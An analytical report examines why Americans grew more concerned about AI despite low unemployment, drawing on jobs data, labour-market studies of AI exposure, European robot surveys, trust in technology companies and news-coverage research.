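Economists disagreed about the jobs report for November 2026. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, payrolls shrank by 6,000, and wages rose more slowly than prices. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong", and Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union, who called it "shockingly weak". Weinberg argued that an economy can't add many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one already has one. Long pointed out that few industries were hiring.

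The loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs in November 2026 means little by itself, but job growth had been weak for well over a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) reported little net change in payrolls between April and November 2025. Later revisions cut the gain for 2025 from 584,000 jobs to 181,000, or about 15,000 a month (Wichita Liberty, *January 2026 Jobs Report*, 2026). Growth was faster but uneven in 2026, with payrolls falling in February, July and November and rising by 214,000 in March (Brown, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

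The number of jobs the country needs depends on how fast its population grows. The population aged 16 and over grew by about 112,000 a month between January and October 2026, and 59.3% of it was employed in October. To keep that share constant, employment would have to rise by about 66,000 a month. Payrolls had grown by an average of 48,000 a month in the year before October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The two figures come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough, but job growth was probably close to what the population required or slightly below it.

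Rainey also reports that the labour force shrank by a million in a year, but most of that fall comes from a change in the statistics rather than from discouraged workers leaving. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted new population estimates with fewer men aged 25 to 54, most of whom work, and more women aged 65 and over, most of whom do not. The bureau calculates that this reduced the measured labour force by 1.417 million and the participation rate by 0.4 percentage points, with no effect on the unemployment rate. It did not revise the earlier months, so any comparison with figures from before January 2026 includes this reduction.

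Without the adjustment, the labour force grew over the year. The published figure was 171.5 million in November 2025 and about 170.5 million a year later. Subtracting 1.4 million from the earlier figure gives 170.1 million, so on a consistent basis the labour force grew by roughly 0.4 million. The adjustment also accounts for more than half of the fall in participation from 62.5% to 61.8%. The labour force's drop of 178,000 in November 2026 is well within the margin of error. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*, a one-month change has to be about 673,000 to be statistically significant.

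The fall in real wages is better evidence of weakness. Average hourly earnings rose 3.0% over the year to $38.10 (Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026)), while prices rose 3.7%. Earnings would have had to reach about $38.36 to keep up with prices. The shortfall of 26 cents an hour is small, about $9 for an average working week, but workers were used to gains in the two previous years.

**The unemployment rate leaves out some people who want more work.** In October 2026, U-6, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' broadest measure of underemployment, was about 7.9%, nearly twice the unemployment rate. Most of the difference came from 4.8 million people who worked part-time but wanted full-time work. Unemployment was also much higher in some groups, at 6.6% for Black workers and 13.9% for teenagers.

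The job market of late 2026 was therefore good for people who had a secure job and did not want to change it. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that employers laid off only 1% of their workers in October, close to a historic low. The market was not strong for people without a job or for employees who wanted a better one.

### What AI has done to employment so far

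People might have been right to ignore the unemployment rate if AI was already causing job losses that did not show up in the national total. Researchers have found signs of such losses among young workers but few elsewhere.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper used monthly payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers, and ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, fell by about 6% among people aged 22 to 25 but grew among older workers.

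Employment among young programmers could have fallen for reasons other than AI. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The researchers therefore compared workers within the same company in the same month. If a bank freezes hiring because borrowing has become expensive, it will hire fewer young programmers and fewer young receptionists, so comparing the two groups removes the effect of the freeze. Even after this adjustment, employment of the youngest workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to those in the least exposed jobs.

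The method cannot control for a shock that hits young programmers harder than young receptionists in the same bank, and the end of the technology boom may have been such a shock. However, the pattern remained when the researchers left out computer occupations. They also found it mainly where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, which is harder to explain by interest rates.

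In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Lichtinger and Hosseini reached a similar result with different data. They used CVs and job advertisements to compare companies that had begun adopting generative AI with those that had not. Junior employment fell in the adopting companies relative to the others, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than dismissed more. Slower hiring is hard for existing staff to notice because their colleagues keep their jobs.

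Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), by contrast, found that chatbots had almost no average effect on earnings or hours in Denmark, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than about 1%. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, teachers and programmers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with non-users to see how their earnings changed after ChatGPT's release. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time.

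The Danish and American results can both be right. Humlum and Vestergaard mainly followed people who already had jobs, whereas the American losses are among people employers never hired. The Danish records also end in 2024, and companies may take years to reorganise around a new tool.

The Budget Lab at Yale University looked at the whole American economy. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues measured how much the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with a dissimilarity index,

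½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share of workers now − share of workers at the start|

The index gives the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the original mix. If an economy goes from 50 clerks and 50 nurses to 45 clerks and 55 nurses, the index is ½ × (5% + 5%), or 5%. The researchers found no discernible disruption. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the American mix changed only about one percentage point more than it had over the same length of time in the early years of the internet, and some of the change had begun before the release.

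This kind of index can miss what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. If software companies stop hiring 23-year-old programmers but keep more of their 40-year-old ones, programmers' share of employment stays the same. So the Budget Lab's result is strong evidence against mass displacement but only weak evidence about whether graduates are finding it harder to get hired.

In 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, based on how people used the company's chatbot, Claude. Their *Labor market impacts of AI* found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but it found tentative signs that employers had slowed hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but both results agree with those of outside researchers.

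Office work does not appear to be collapsing in official data from late 2026. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over fell from 3.0% in February to 2.6% in October. Professional and business services, which include lawyers, accountants and consultants, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. Irwin notes that finance and professional services, two of the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI, accounted for much of October's rise in vacancies. But those vacancies may not be filled, and the graduate figures exclude everyone under 25. The information sector, which includes software publishing, film and news, was still shrinking, losing 21,000 jobs in August and 11,000 in September.

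None of this can explain the 2023 jump in concern, because any effect on young workers was still small in August of that year and the first prominent studies appeared two years later. The effect on hiring may have contributed to the later rise in concern among adults under 30.

### Europe's recovery and attitudes to robots

Europeans became more cautious about robots between 2012 and 2017, even though unemployment fell. Gnambs and Appel (2019), in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, found this change in the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries to the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey. Over the same period, unemployment in the European Union fell from about 11% to about 8%, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Attitudes to robots should have improved under the moderation hypothesis, which holds that people fear machines less as jobs become easier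 to find.

The share of Europeans with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in early 2012 to 64% in late 2014 and 61% in early 2017. The larger drop came while unemployment was still nearly as high as in early 2012, and attitudes worsened more slowly once the recovery was under way. Taken alone, these totals are compatible with the hypothesis that a strong job market reassures people. Something made robots less popular throughout the period, and the recovery may have softened its effect.

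Attitudes to robots at work fit the hypothesis less well. Gnambs and Appel found that these attitudes had become markedly more negative in the most recent years, just when jobs were returning. If a better job market reassured people, we would expect to see it in their attitudes to robots at work before any others.

These results call for caution because there are only three surveys, even fewer than Pew's six. In 2017 the Eurobarometer also asked about "robots and artificial intelligence" instead of robots alone, so respondents may have pictured different machines. And European unemployment was still high by American standards that year. The job market had improved from terrible to mediocre, but people may not feel safe until it is good.

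Dekker and colleagues, however, compared countries and found that in 2012 people were somewhat more afraid of robots at work where economic conditions were poor. Both results could well be true, since lasting differences between countries, such as how well the state protects people who lose their jobs, may shape fear more than a few years of recovery do.

Inequality may be one of those lasting differences. In *Are Robots/AI Viewed as More of a Workforce Threat in Unequal Societies?*, Shoss and Ciarlante (2022) also used Eurobarometer data and found that people in countries with more unequal incomes were more likely to see robots and AI as a threat to jobs. Unequal countries differ in many other ways, so the study does not prove that inequality causes the fear. But it plausibly could, and low unemployment might not help.

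Suppose a worker earning $1,000 a week loses her job and finds another in six weeks. She loses $6,000 in wages during the search. If the new job pays 20% less and she stays in it for ten years, the pay cut costs her about $104,000. A tight labour market shortens the search, but most of her loss comes from the lower wage. In a country where wages differ little between jobs, she would risk a smaller pay cut. Incomes are more unequal in the United States than in nearly every country in the European Union, so American workers may have more reason to fear ending up in a worse job than a long search.

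### Why people were not reassured

One explanation is that people were thinking about future jobs and knew that current unemployment is a poor guide to them. They would be right, since US unemployment rose from 4.4% in May 2007 to 10.0% in October 2009. If the current rate is a poor guide to the next two or three years, it is almost useless for the 10 or 20 years that Gallup and Pew ask about. This explanation fits the 2023 jump in concern well, because ChatGPT changed what people expected machines to be able to do without changing the number of jobs. But it does not explain why concern rose just as much among pensioners.

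Inflation is a less convincing explanation, though it did make Americans gloomy about an economy with plenty of jobs. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, which combines people's views of their own finances and of the economy, fell to a record low of 50 in June 2022, when unemployment was 3.6%. Stantcheva (2024), in *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?*, found that people tend to credit their pay rises to their own performance and blame price rises on others, so they do not feel that higher wages make up for higher prices. People who were gloomy about the economy might well have been more negative about AI too.

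But Americans' view of the economy improved during the months when concern about AI jumped. Consumer sentiment rose from about 60 in December 2022 to about 69 in August 2023, inflation fell from 6.5% to 3.7%, and pay began to grow faster than prices. Concern about AI had barely changed in 2022, when sentiment was at its lowest. Germany and France also had high inflation that year, yet more people there came to see benefits in AI. Prices never came back down, but resentment of them was already widespread by December 2022, before the jump. Inflation may have made Americans quicker to distrust new promises of prosperity, but it cannot have caused the jump. The renewed fall in real wages may have added to the negativity of 2026.

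The difficulties of new graduates explain more about the years after 2024, but they barely affected the national unemployment rate. In October 2026, 778,000 unemployed people were looking for their first job, out of a labour force of 171 million. If their number had doubled, the unemployment rate would have risen only from 4.1% to 4.6%. Most employees had little reason to notice these difficulties, since their employers were laying off so few people.

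A low-hire, low-fire market should therefore divide people by age, making newcomers anxious and leaving established workers calm. Attitudes towards AI roughly followed this pattern between 2024 and 2026, when concern rose sharply among adults under 30 and fell among people aged 50 to 64. A young person who has sent out 100 applications and reads that AI is replacing junior staff can easily blame AI, without knowing whether AI or high interest rates made it hard to find work.

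The match between weak graduate hiring and young adults' concern about AI does not prove that one caused the other. Young adults' worries about creativity and relationships might have grown without any change in hiring. Weak graduate hiring also does not explain why concern rose in every age group in 2023, when the hiring rate was normal.

The remaining possibility is that the worry was never mainly about jobs. Most people gave Pew reasons unrelated to work, and a strong job market could not have reassured them about those. This is probably the largest part of the answer for 2023, and it explains why pensioners reacted as strongly as workers and why the state of hiring made so little difference. But it cannot be the whole answer, because since 2024 fear about jobs in general has grown most in the same age group as overall concern about AI.

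These explanations can all be partly true, and their importance seems to have changed over time. Worries unrelated to work and fears about the distant future fit the 2023 jump best. Weak hiring is a more likely explanation for the later change among young people.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

National totals cannot settle the matter, because there is only one national job market and everything else changed along with it. Comparisons between individuals would be more informative, since each explanation predicts that different people should have become more negative:

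| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| People judge future jobs | Concern grew most among people who came to expect AI to do their kind of work, whatever the state of hiring in their area. A believable forecast of plentiful jobs in 20 years would calm them, but news of low unemployment today would not. |
| Inflation soured people's views | Concern grew most among people whose pay fell behind prices, and they became more negative about other new technologies too. |
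| Graduates met a market that others did not see | Concern grew most among people who had recently looked for work, and among their parents. It grew less among young people with secure jobs. |
| The worry was never mainly about jobs | Concern grew equally among people who had and had not looked for work. Protection against fakes or misuse of data would calm them more than a job guarantee would. |

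Pew could test some of these predictions because it surveys many of the same people repeatedly. If it asked panel members whether they had lost a job or looked for one since the last survey, it could compare how answers about AI changed among those who had and those who hadn't. But the sample of people who had lost a job would be small. At a monthly layoff rate of 1%, about 8% of 6,000 employees surveyed, or 480 people, would lose a job over eight months. If weighting doubled the variance, the margin of error for their answers would be about 6 points, so Pew could detect a large effect of losing a job but would probably miss a small one.

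Comparing states would also help show whether weak hiring made young adults more concerned about AI. The same chatbots became available in every state at the same time, but hiring was much weaker in some states than in others. If concern rose most where hiring fell most, the job market would be a likely cause. The comparison would still need to account for each state's industries, since a state with many software companies would have both more exposure to AI and a sharper fall in hiring after the technology boom.

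To test whether job market figures reassure people, researchers could show one random group the current unemployment rate, a second group the hiring rate, and a third group nothing, then ask everyone the Pew concern question. If the unemployment rate made no difference but the hiring rate made young people more concerned, that would support the view that people know how hard it is to find work and that the unemployment rate is the wrong measure of it. If neither figure made a difference, researchers would have more reason to look for causes outside the job market.

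## Distrust carried over from social media and technology companies

One possible cause outside the job market is distrust carried over from people's earlier experience with social media and technology companies. Americans had lost much of their goodwill towards these companies years before ChatGPT appeared, and people who distrust companies tend to be more negative about AI. But trust in technology companies was steady when concern about AI jumped in 2023, so this distrust could have contributed to the jump only in combination with something new.

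### How distrust of a company becomes distrust of its product

Few people can check what a chatbot does with their messages or how often it is wrong. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, describe trust as a shortcut for people who can't assess an innovation themselves and so rely on their opinion of the institutions behind it.

Suppose a woman believes that 10% of new products from careful companies harm their users, and that 50% of those from careless companies do. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot's maker is careless, she puts the risk of harm at 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%. If years of bad experience with social media raise her estimate of that chance to 80%, she puts the risk at 42%, even though she has learned nothing new about the chatbot.

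A person's opinion of a technology company affects her view of AI only once she connects the two. Someone who thought of AI in 2021 as speech recognition or something in films could deeply distrust Facebook and still have mixed feelings about AI.

People seem to use this shortcut when they judge governments. Poushter and colleagues found that trust in the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI closely follows people's general opinion of each. Indonesians and South Africans, for example, tend to like China better than the United States and are also more likely to trust China to regulate AI, though probably few of them have compared the two countries' rules.

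### The decline of trust in technology companies

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether technology companies have a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the country. Its *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* (2019) reported that the share answering "positive" fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in July 2019, with similar declines in both parties. Its *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024) continues the series to January 2024.

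The later figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Pew moved the question from telephone interviews to its online panel. In the summer of 2019 it used both methods, and the positive share was 50% by telephone and 58% online. On the telephone, 17% said that the effect was mixed or neutral, or gave no opinion. Online, only 2% left the question unanswered. Counting only people who chose an answer, with the formula positive ÷ (positive + negative), removes nearly all of the difference (figures in per cent):

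| Survey | Method | Positive | Negative | Positive among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Telephone | 68 | 18 | 79 |
| September–October 2015 | Telephone | 71 | 17 | 81 |
| July 2019 | Telephone | 50 | 33 | 60 |
| July–August 2019 | Online | 58 | 40 | 59 |
| July 2021 | Online | 52 | 46 | 53 |
| October 2022 | Online | 49 | 47 | 51 |
| January 2024 | Online | 53 | 44 | 55 |

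On this measure, technology companies lost about 21 points between 2015 and mid-2019 and another 8 by October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. Americans were then evenly divided about technology companies, while only 40% thought that banks had a positive effect and 25% thought so of large corporations. Krugman therefore slightly overstates the decline when he writes that the goodwill had "evaporated" by then.

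### What went wrong

The largest fall came in the years when people learned how social media companies handled personal data and political content. False stories spread widely on Facebook and Twitter before the 2016 presidential election. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. That year, 55% of Americans told Pew that technology companies had too much power and influence, and 72% thought it likely that social media companies deliberately censored political views the companies disliked.

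The best-known evidence of harm to teenagers came in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked Facebook research. The company's staff had found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Most of the decline in trust had already happened by then, and the positive share fell by only 3 points between July 2021 and October 2022. The leak therefore cannot have been the main cause of the decline, though it may have prevented a recovery.

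Much of the fall between the two online surveys of 2019 and 2021 was among Republicans, whose share with positive views dropped from 58% to 38%. Democrats' views hardly changed. Facebook and Twitter had suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, which probably angered many Republicans. By January 2024 the Republican share had recovered to 49%.

Krugman also blames "enshittification", in which companies make a service worse for users once they depend on it, such as when a search engine fills its first page with advertisements. This complaint is plausible, but Pew's question can't show how many people had it in mind, or how much each scandal mattered.

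Most Americans view computers, the internet and smartphones favorably, but far fewer say the same of social media or AI. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 72% of American citizens said that computers had a positive effect on their own lives. The figure was also 72% for the internet and 65% for smartphones, but only 35% for social media and 30% for AI. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, but the gaps are large. Many people were neutral or unsure about AI, perhaps because they had used it less.

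### Trust in businesses to use AI

In 2026, Gallup found that 27% of Americans, and only 20% of adults under 30, had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. The national share was below 27% in 2023 and 2024 and rose to 31% in 2025 before falling again. Answers to Gallup's question about harm also improved and then worsened.

Answers to the two questions may move together because both measure attitudes to AI. A person who decides that chatbots are harmless may also conclude that businesses can be trusted with them. Gallup measures confidence in large technology companies in a separate survey that does not mention AI, which makes it a better guide to carried-over distrust. Gallup (2026) found that 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in these companies in June 2026, the lowest share since it began asking in 2020.

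Groups that are more negative about AI also tend to have less confidence in large technology companies. Among people aged 18 to 34, 56% had very little confidence in them, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over. 12% of women had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence, compared with 26% of men. The survey covered 1,001 people, so the margin of error for a gap between two age groups is roughly 10 points, much less than the 29-point gap between these two.

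### Are people who distrust companies more negative about AI?

Many researchers have found a link between trust and attitudes to AI in individuals, but few have measured trust in technology companies in particular.

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 US adults in April and May 2021, well before ChatGPT. They used four survey items to measure each of four general outlooks, including techno-scepticism. Techno-sceptics are uncomfortable with new technology, doubt that it can solve social problems and are cynical about its developers' intentions. The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked equations whose coefficients are chosen to match the correlations among all the answers as closely as possible. The model allowed each outlook to affect support for AI directly,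 or indirectly by changing how much benefit people expected from it.

In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) describe techno-scepticism as a strong predictor of support for using AI. They measured it partly with the statement that new technologies are more about making profits than about making people's lives better, which comes close to distrust of companies. Another statement was "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies". Someone who agrees with that will almost by definition be uneasy about AI, whatever they think of Google or Facebook, so part of the link is not evidence of carried-over distrust.

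Palm and colleagues surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and found that concern about AI varied with experience of chatbots, trust in science, support for caution about innovation, and sex. They measured trust in science by asking about the effects of science on society, such as whether it replaces old problems with new ones. Their results suggest that people's wider beliefs shape their reaction to AI, but the researchers did not test distrust of companies.

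The clearest indication of how large the effect of trust might be comes from Rice and Wu, who analysed Pew interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 countries and territories, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020. On average, 65% of people who gave a clear answer thought that AI had been good for society. Those who trusted institutions more were more likely to think so, but the effect was small. Trust, age, sex, education, religion, views on science, science news and where people lived together explained 14% of the variation in one analysis and 19% in another. Even if trust alone had explained all of the 14%, its correlation with opinion of AI would have been only √0.14, or about 0.37. The true figure must be lower, because where people lived explained at least 5% by itself.

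Business leaders were only one of five institutions in Rice and Wu's measure of trust, alongside the national government, the military, the news media and scientists. A measure of trust in technology companies might have predicted opinion of AI better. Feelings about AI may also have become more closely tied to trust in companies since 2020, when few people had knowingly used a product sold as AI.

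In autumn 2024, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues surveyed 11,259 people, including 1,346 Americans, about their trust in AI and in major technology companies for *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (2026). People with positive attitudes to AI consistently had more trust in both. The sample included only people who had used AI, so it left out anyone whose distrust had kept them from trying it. The link could well be stronger in the whole population.

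The direction of cause and effect is uncertain in all this research. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that general outlooks shape views of AI, while Cvetkovic and colleagues used attitudes to AI to predict trust in companies. Both surveyed each person only once, so neither could show which attitude came first. A person may distrust AI because Facebook misused her data, or she may think worse of technology companies because they keep adding AI to her phone.

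### Do countries that dislike social media worry more about AI?

If distrust carries over from social media, we would expect more concern about AI in countries where more people think social media has done damage. Wike, Silver and colleagues (2022), in *Social Media Seen as Mostly Good for Democracy Across Many Nations*, asked people in 19 countries whether social media had been good or bad for democracy in their country. Sixteen of those countries were also in Pew's 2025 survey on AI. This table ranks them on both questions, with 1 as the most negative and tied countries sharing the average of their ranks:

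| Country | Social media bad for democracy, 2022 | Rank | More concerned about AI, 2025 | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64% | 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Netherlands | 54% | 2 | 34% | 10 | 8 |
| France | 51% | 3 | 35% | 9 | 6 |
| Australia | 50% | 4 | 49% | 3 | 1 |
| Britain | 48% | 5 | 39% | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Canada | 47% | 6 | 45% | 5 | 1 |
| Germany | 41% | 7 | 29% | 13 | 6 |
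| Italy | 40% | 8 | 50% | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Greece | 35% | 9.5 | 47% | 4 | 5.5 |
| Spain | 35% | 9.5 | 39% | 6.5 | 3 |
| South Korea | 32% | 11.5 | 16% | 16 | 4.5 |
| Sweden | 32% | 11.5 | 31% | 12 | 0.5 |
| Israel | 25% | 13 | 21% | 15 | 2 |
| Japan | 23% | 14 | 28% | 14 | 0 |
| Hungary | 22% | 15 | 33% | 11 | 4 |
| Poland | 15% | 16 | 37% | 8 | 8 |

The rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For *n* countries it is

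1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 326.5, so the correlation is 1 − 1,959 ÷ 4,080, or about 0.52. Countries that are more negative about social media tend to be more concerned about AI.

This result is fragile because it rests on only 16 countries. The correlation barely reaches the threshold for statistical significance, about 0.50, and its 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0 to about 0.8. Leaving out the United States lowers the correlation to 0.43, while leaving out Poland raises it to 0.60. Leaving out all four English-speaking countries lowers it to 0.29. Much of the pattern therefore comes from Americans, Australians, Britons and Canadians, who are fairly negative about both and may share other reasons for that, such as the same English-language news and entertainment.

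Later data from two more countries are mixed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Majorities in Most Countries Surveyed Say Social Media Is Good for Democracy* reports that 77% of people in both Nigeria and Mexico thought social media had been good for their democracy. Concern about AI was low in Nigeria (24%) but about average in Mexico (35%).

Americans stand out most in their views of social media. Wike and colleagues found that 79% of Americans thought the internet and social media had made people more politically divided, and 69% thought they had made political talk less civil, both the highest shares in the survey. But answers to a question about democracy also reflect how people feel about politics, and Americans who are unhappy with their political system may blame social media for its problems.

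### Why did concern rise in 2023 and not earlier?

Carried-over distrust has a problem with timing. The table below sets Americans' confidence in large technology companies (Gallup) and the share who thought technology companies had a positive effect (Pew) beside the share who were more concerned than excited about AI, in per cent:

| Year | Confidence in large technology companies | Technology companies have a positive effect | More concerned about AI |
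|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32 | – | – |
| 2021 | 29 | 52 | 37 |
| 2022 | 26 | 49 | 38 |
| 2023 | 26 | – | 52 |
| 2024 | 27 | 53 | 51 |
| 2025 | 24 | – | 50 |
| 2026 | 20 | – | 52 |

Confidence in large technology companies was the same in June 2023 as a year earlier, and Pew's measure improved by 4 points between October 2022 and January 2024. Concern about AI rose by 14 points in the meantime. When confidence fell from 2024 to 2026, overall concern about AI hardly changed.

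Distrust could still have mattered if something made people apply it to AI. The most likely trigger is ChatGPT's release, which turned AI from an invisible part of other services into a product with a company's name on it. OpenAI was unknown to most Americans and had never run a social network, but Microsoft soon put a chatbot into its search engine. News coverage and the industry's own warnings may also have led people to extend their distrust to AI. On this account, people reacted when the new products appeared, and the strength of their reaction depended on how much they already distrusted technology companies.

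This explanation fits France less well. In 2022, half of French people thought social media had been bad for their democracy, but the French have since come to see more benefits in AI. Distrust and the arrival of chatbots were evidently not enough to turn French opinion against AI.

Pew may already have the data to test whether distrust of technology companies caused the 14-point rise in concern about AI. It asked members of the same panel about technology companies in October 2022 and about AI in December 2022 and August 2023. If carried-over distrust caused the rise, concern should have grown most among the 47% of Americans who already thought technology companies had a negative effect. Concern in that group would have had to rise by about 30 points to account for the whole increase, and Pew's samples are easily large enough to detect that. If concern rose equally among people who liked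 technology companies, carried-over distrust would be a poor explanation.

Changes within the parties fit the explanation better than the national totals do. In 2022, 74% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats thought social media had been bad for democracy, and Republicans were also more concerned about AI. After Trump returned to office in 2025, with the heads of several technology companies at his inauguration, Democrats' confidence in large technology companies fell by at least 10 points in a year, according to Gallup. By June 2026 it was 13%, compared with 29% among Republicans, and Democrats were now more concerned about AI than Republicans were. But Democrats also lost confidence in many other institutions in 2025, so the change may reflect their unhappiness with the country's direction.

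By 2026, distrust may also have been spreading from AI back to technology companies. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 32% to 41% in a single year. No other institution in the survey had a similar increase. In the same year, people became more pessimistic about AI and jobs, and resistance to data centres grew. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which trust in technology companies also fell by 3 percentage points worldwide going into 2026.

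### General pessimism as a rival explanation

Perhaps Americans became gloomier about everything, including technology companies and AI. Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* raised this possibility in response to Pew's 2019 figures, noting that churches, colleges and the media had also lost favour. Rice and Wu's results make it plausible too, because people who trusted one of the five institutions in the study tended to trust the others. The link between this trust and attitudes to AI could therefore reflect a generally trusting or suspicious outlook.

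Pew's figures for other institutions show when the loss of trust was peculiar to technology. These are the changes in the share of Americans who thought each had a positive effect, in percentage points:

| Institution | 2015 to July 2019, by telephone | Summer 2019 to January 2024, online |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | −21 | −5 |
| Colleges and universities | −13 | −3 |
| Churches and religious organisations | −9 | +1 |
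| Banks | −1 | −12 |
| Large corporations | −1 | −7 |
| Labour unions | 0 | 0 |

Before mid-2019, technology companies lost far more goodwill than any other institution on this list, while opinion of banks and large corporations hardly changed, so general pessimism or a general dislike of business cannot explain the drop. After 2019, however, technology companies lost less goodwill than banks and large corporations. Pew Research Center's *Anti-corporate sentiment in U.S. is now widespread in both parties* describes how Republicans joined Democrats in their low opinion of big business. By the time ChatGPT appeared, Americans had reasons to distrust the companies selling it both as technology companies and as large companies.

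General pessimism, like carried-over distrust, does not easily explain the 2023 jump in concern about AI. Gallup's average for confidence in 14 American institutions only slipped from 27% in 2022 to 26% in 2023, while concern about AI rose 14 points. Since then, concern has not fallen in response to improvements in the national mood. *On the Country's 250th Anniversary* (Smith, Cooperman and Deane, 2026) reports that Americans were more satisfied with the country's direction in 2025 than during much of 2020 to 2024. The share who expect the economy to be stronger by 2050 also rose by 11 points between 2023 and 2026.

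Young adults are the best group for telling the two explanations apart, because their concern about AI has grown most since 2023. They are more pessimistic than older people about the distant future. Smith and colleagues found that 36% of adults under 30 expected a stronger economy by 2050, compared with 50% of people aged 65 and over. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with the country's direction (28% and 31%), and more of the younger group said they felt happy when thinking about the future (59% and 48%).

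Young Americans' distrust is also concentrated on large companies. In Gallup's 2026 survey, people aged 18 to 34 were 29 points more likely than those aged 55 and over to have very little confidence in large technology companies, and 25 points more likely to have very little in big business. The gap was 6 points for Congress and 4 for newspapers, both within the margin of error. Young adults' growing concern about AI therefore fits with distrust of companies better than with general pessimism, although that distrust may extend to big business as a whole.

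## News coverage and warnings from the AI industry

News coverage of AI grew about sixfold after ChatGPT's release. It reached pensioners as easily as workers, which may help explain why concern jumped in every age group in 2023. But most of the coverage was not negative, and the best-known warning from an AI company about jobs came almost two years after the jump in concern.

News could have affected opinion in three ways. More coverage could have led people to form a view on a subject they had hardly thought about, even if the coverage was no more negative than before. The tone of the coverage could have become more negative. Or journalists could have passed on warnings from people who seemed knowledgeable, such as AI scientists and the heads of AI companies.

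### The amount and tone of AI news

To compare the news before and after ChatGPT, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the *Daily Mail*. The articles appeared in the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. Software labelled the kind of situation that the words in each sentence about AI describe, such as someone giving a warning. The researchers picked out the labels that concerned danger, and two people then read 400 of these sentences to see what part AI played in them. The ranges in this table are the two readers' separate results:

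| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with language about danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 31–35% | 64–68% |
| Danger sentences about a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–31% |

More than four-fifths of the growth in news about danger came from the growth in AI news as a whole. About 50 articles a month used language about danger before the release, and about 377 did afterwards. If their share of AI news had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 a month.

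This calculation understates how much the content changed, because after ChatGPT's release the sentences described AI itself as the danger much more often. Before then, many were neutral or described AI as protection against some other danger. Language about warnings also became up to three times as common. Part of the change may come from a different mix of publishers, though, since only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before ChatGPT's release.

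Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, found far less negativity. They collected 24,827 articles about language models, the technology behind chatbots, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. Software rated 66% of the articles neutral and 28% positive, which leaves about 6% negative. The collection includes 3,076 items from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' own announcements. Even if the software rated all of these items positive, the remaining positive articles would outnumber the negative ones by more than two to one.

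Both results can be right, because an article can mention fraud or job losses and still be neutral overall. Xian and colleagues found that tone varied by subject, with articles about business mostly positive and those about regulation and security neutral to negative. National newspapers in the United States were less positive than foreign outlets or local and specialised American ones.

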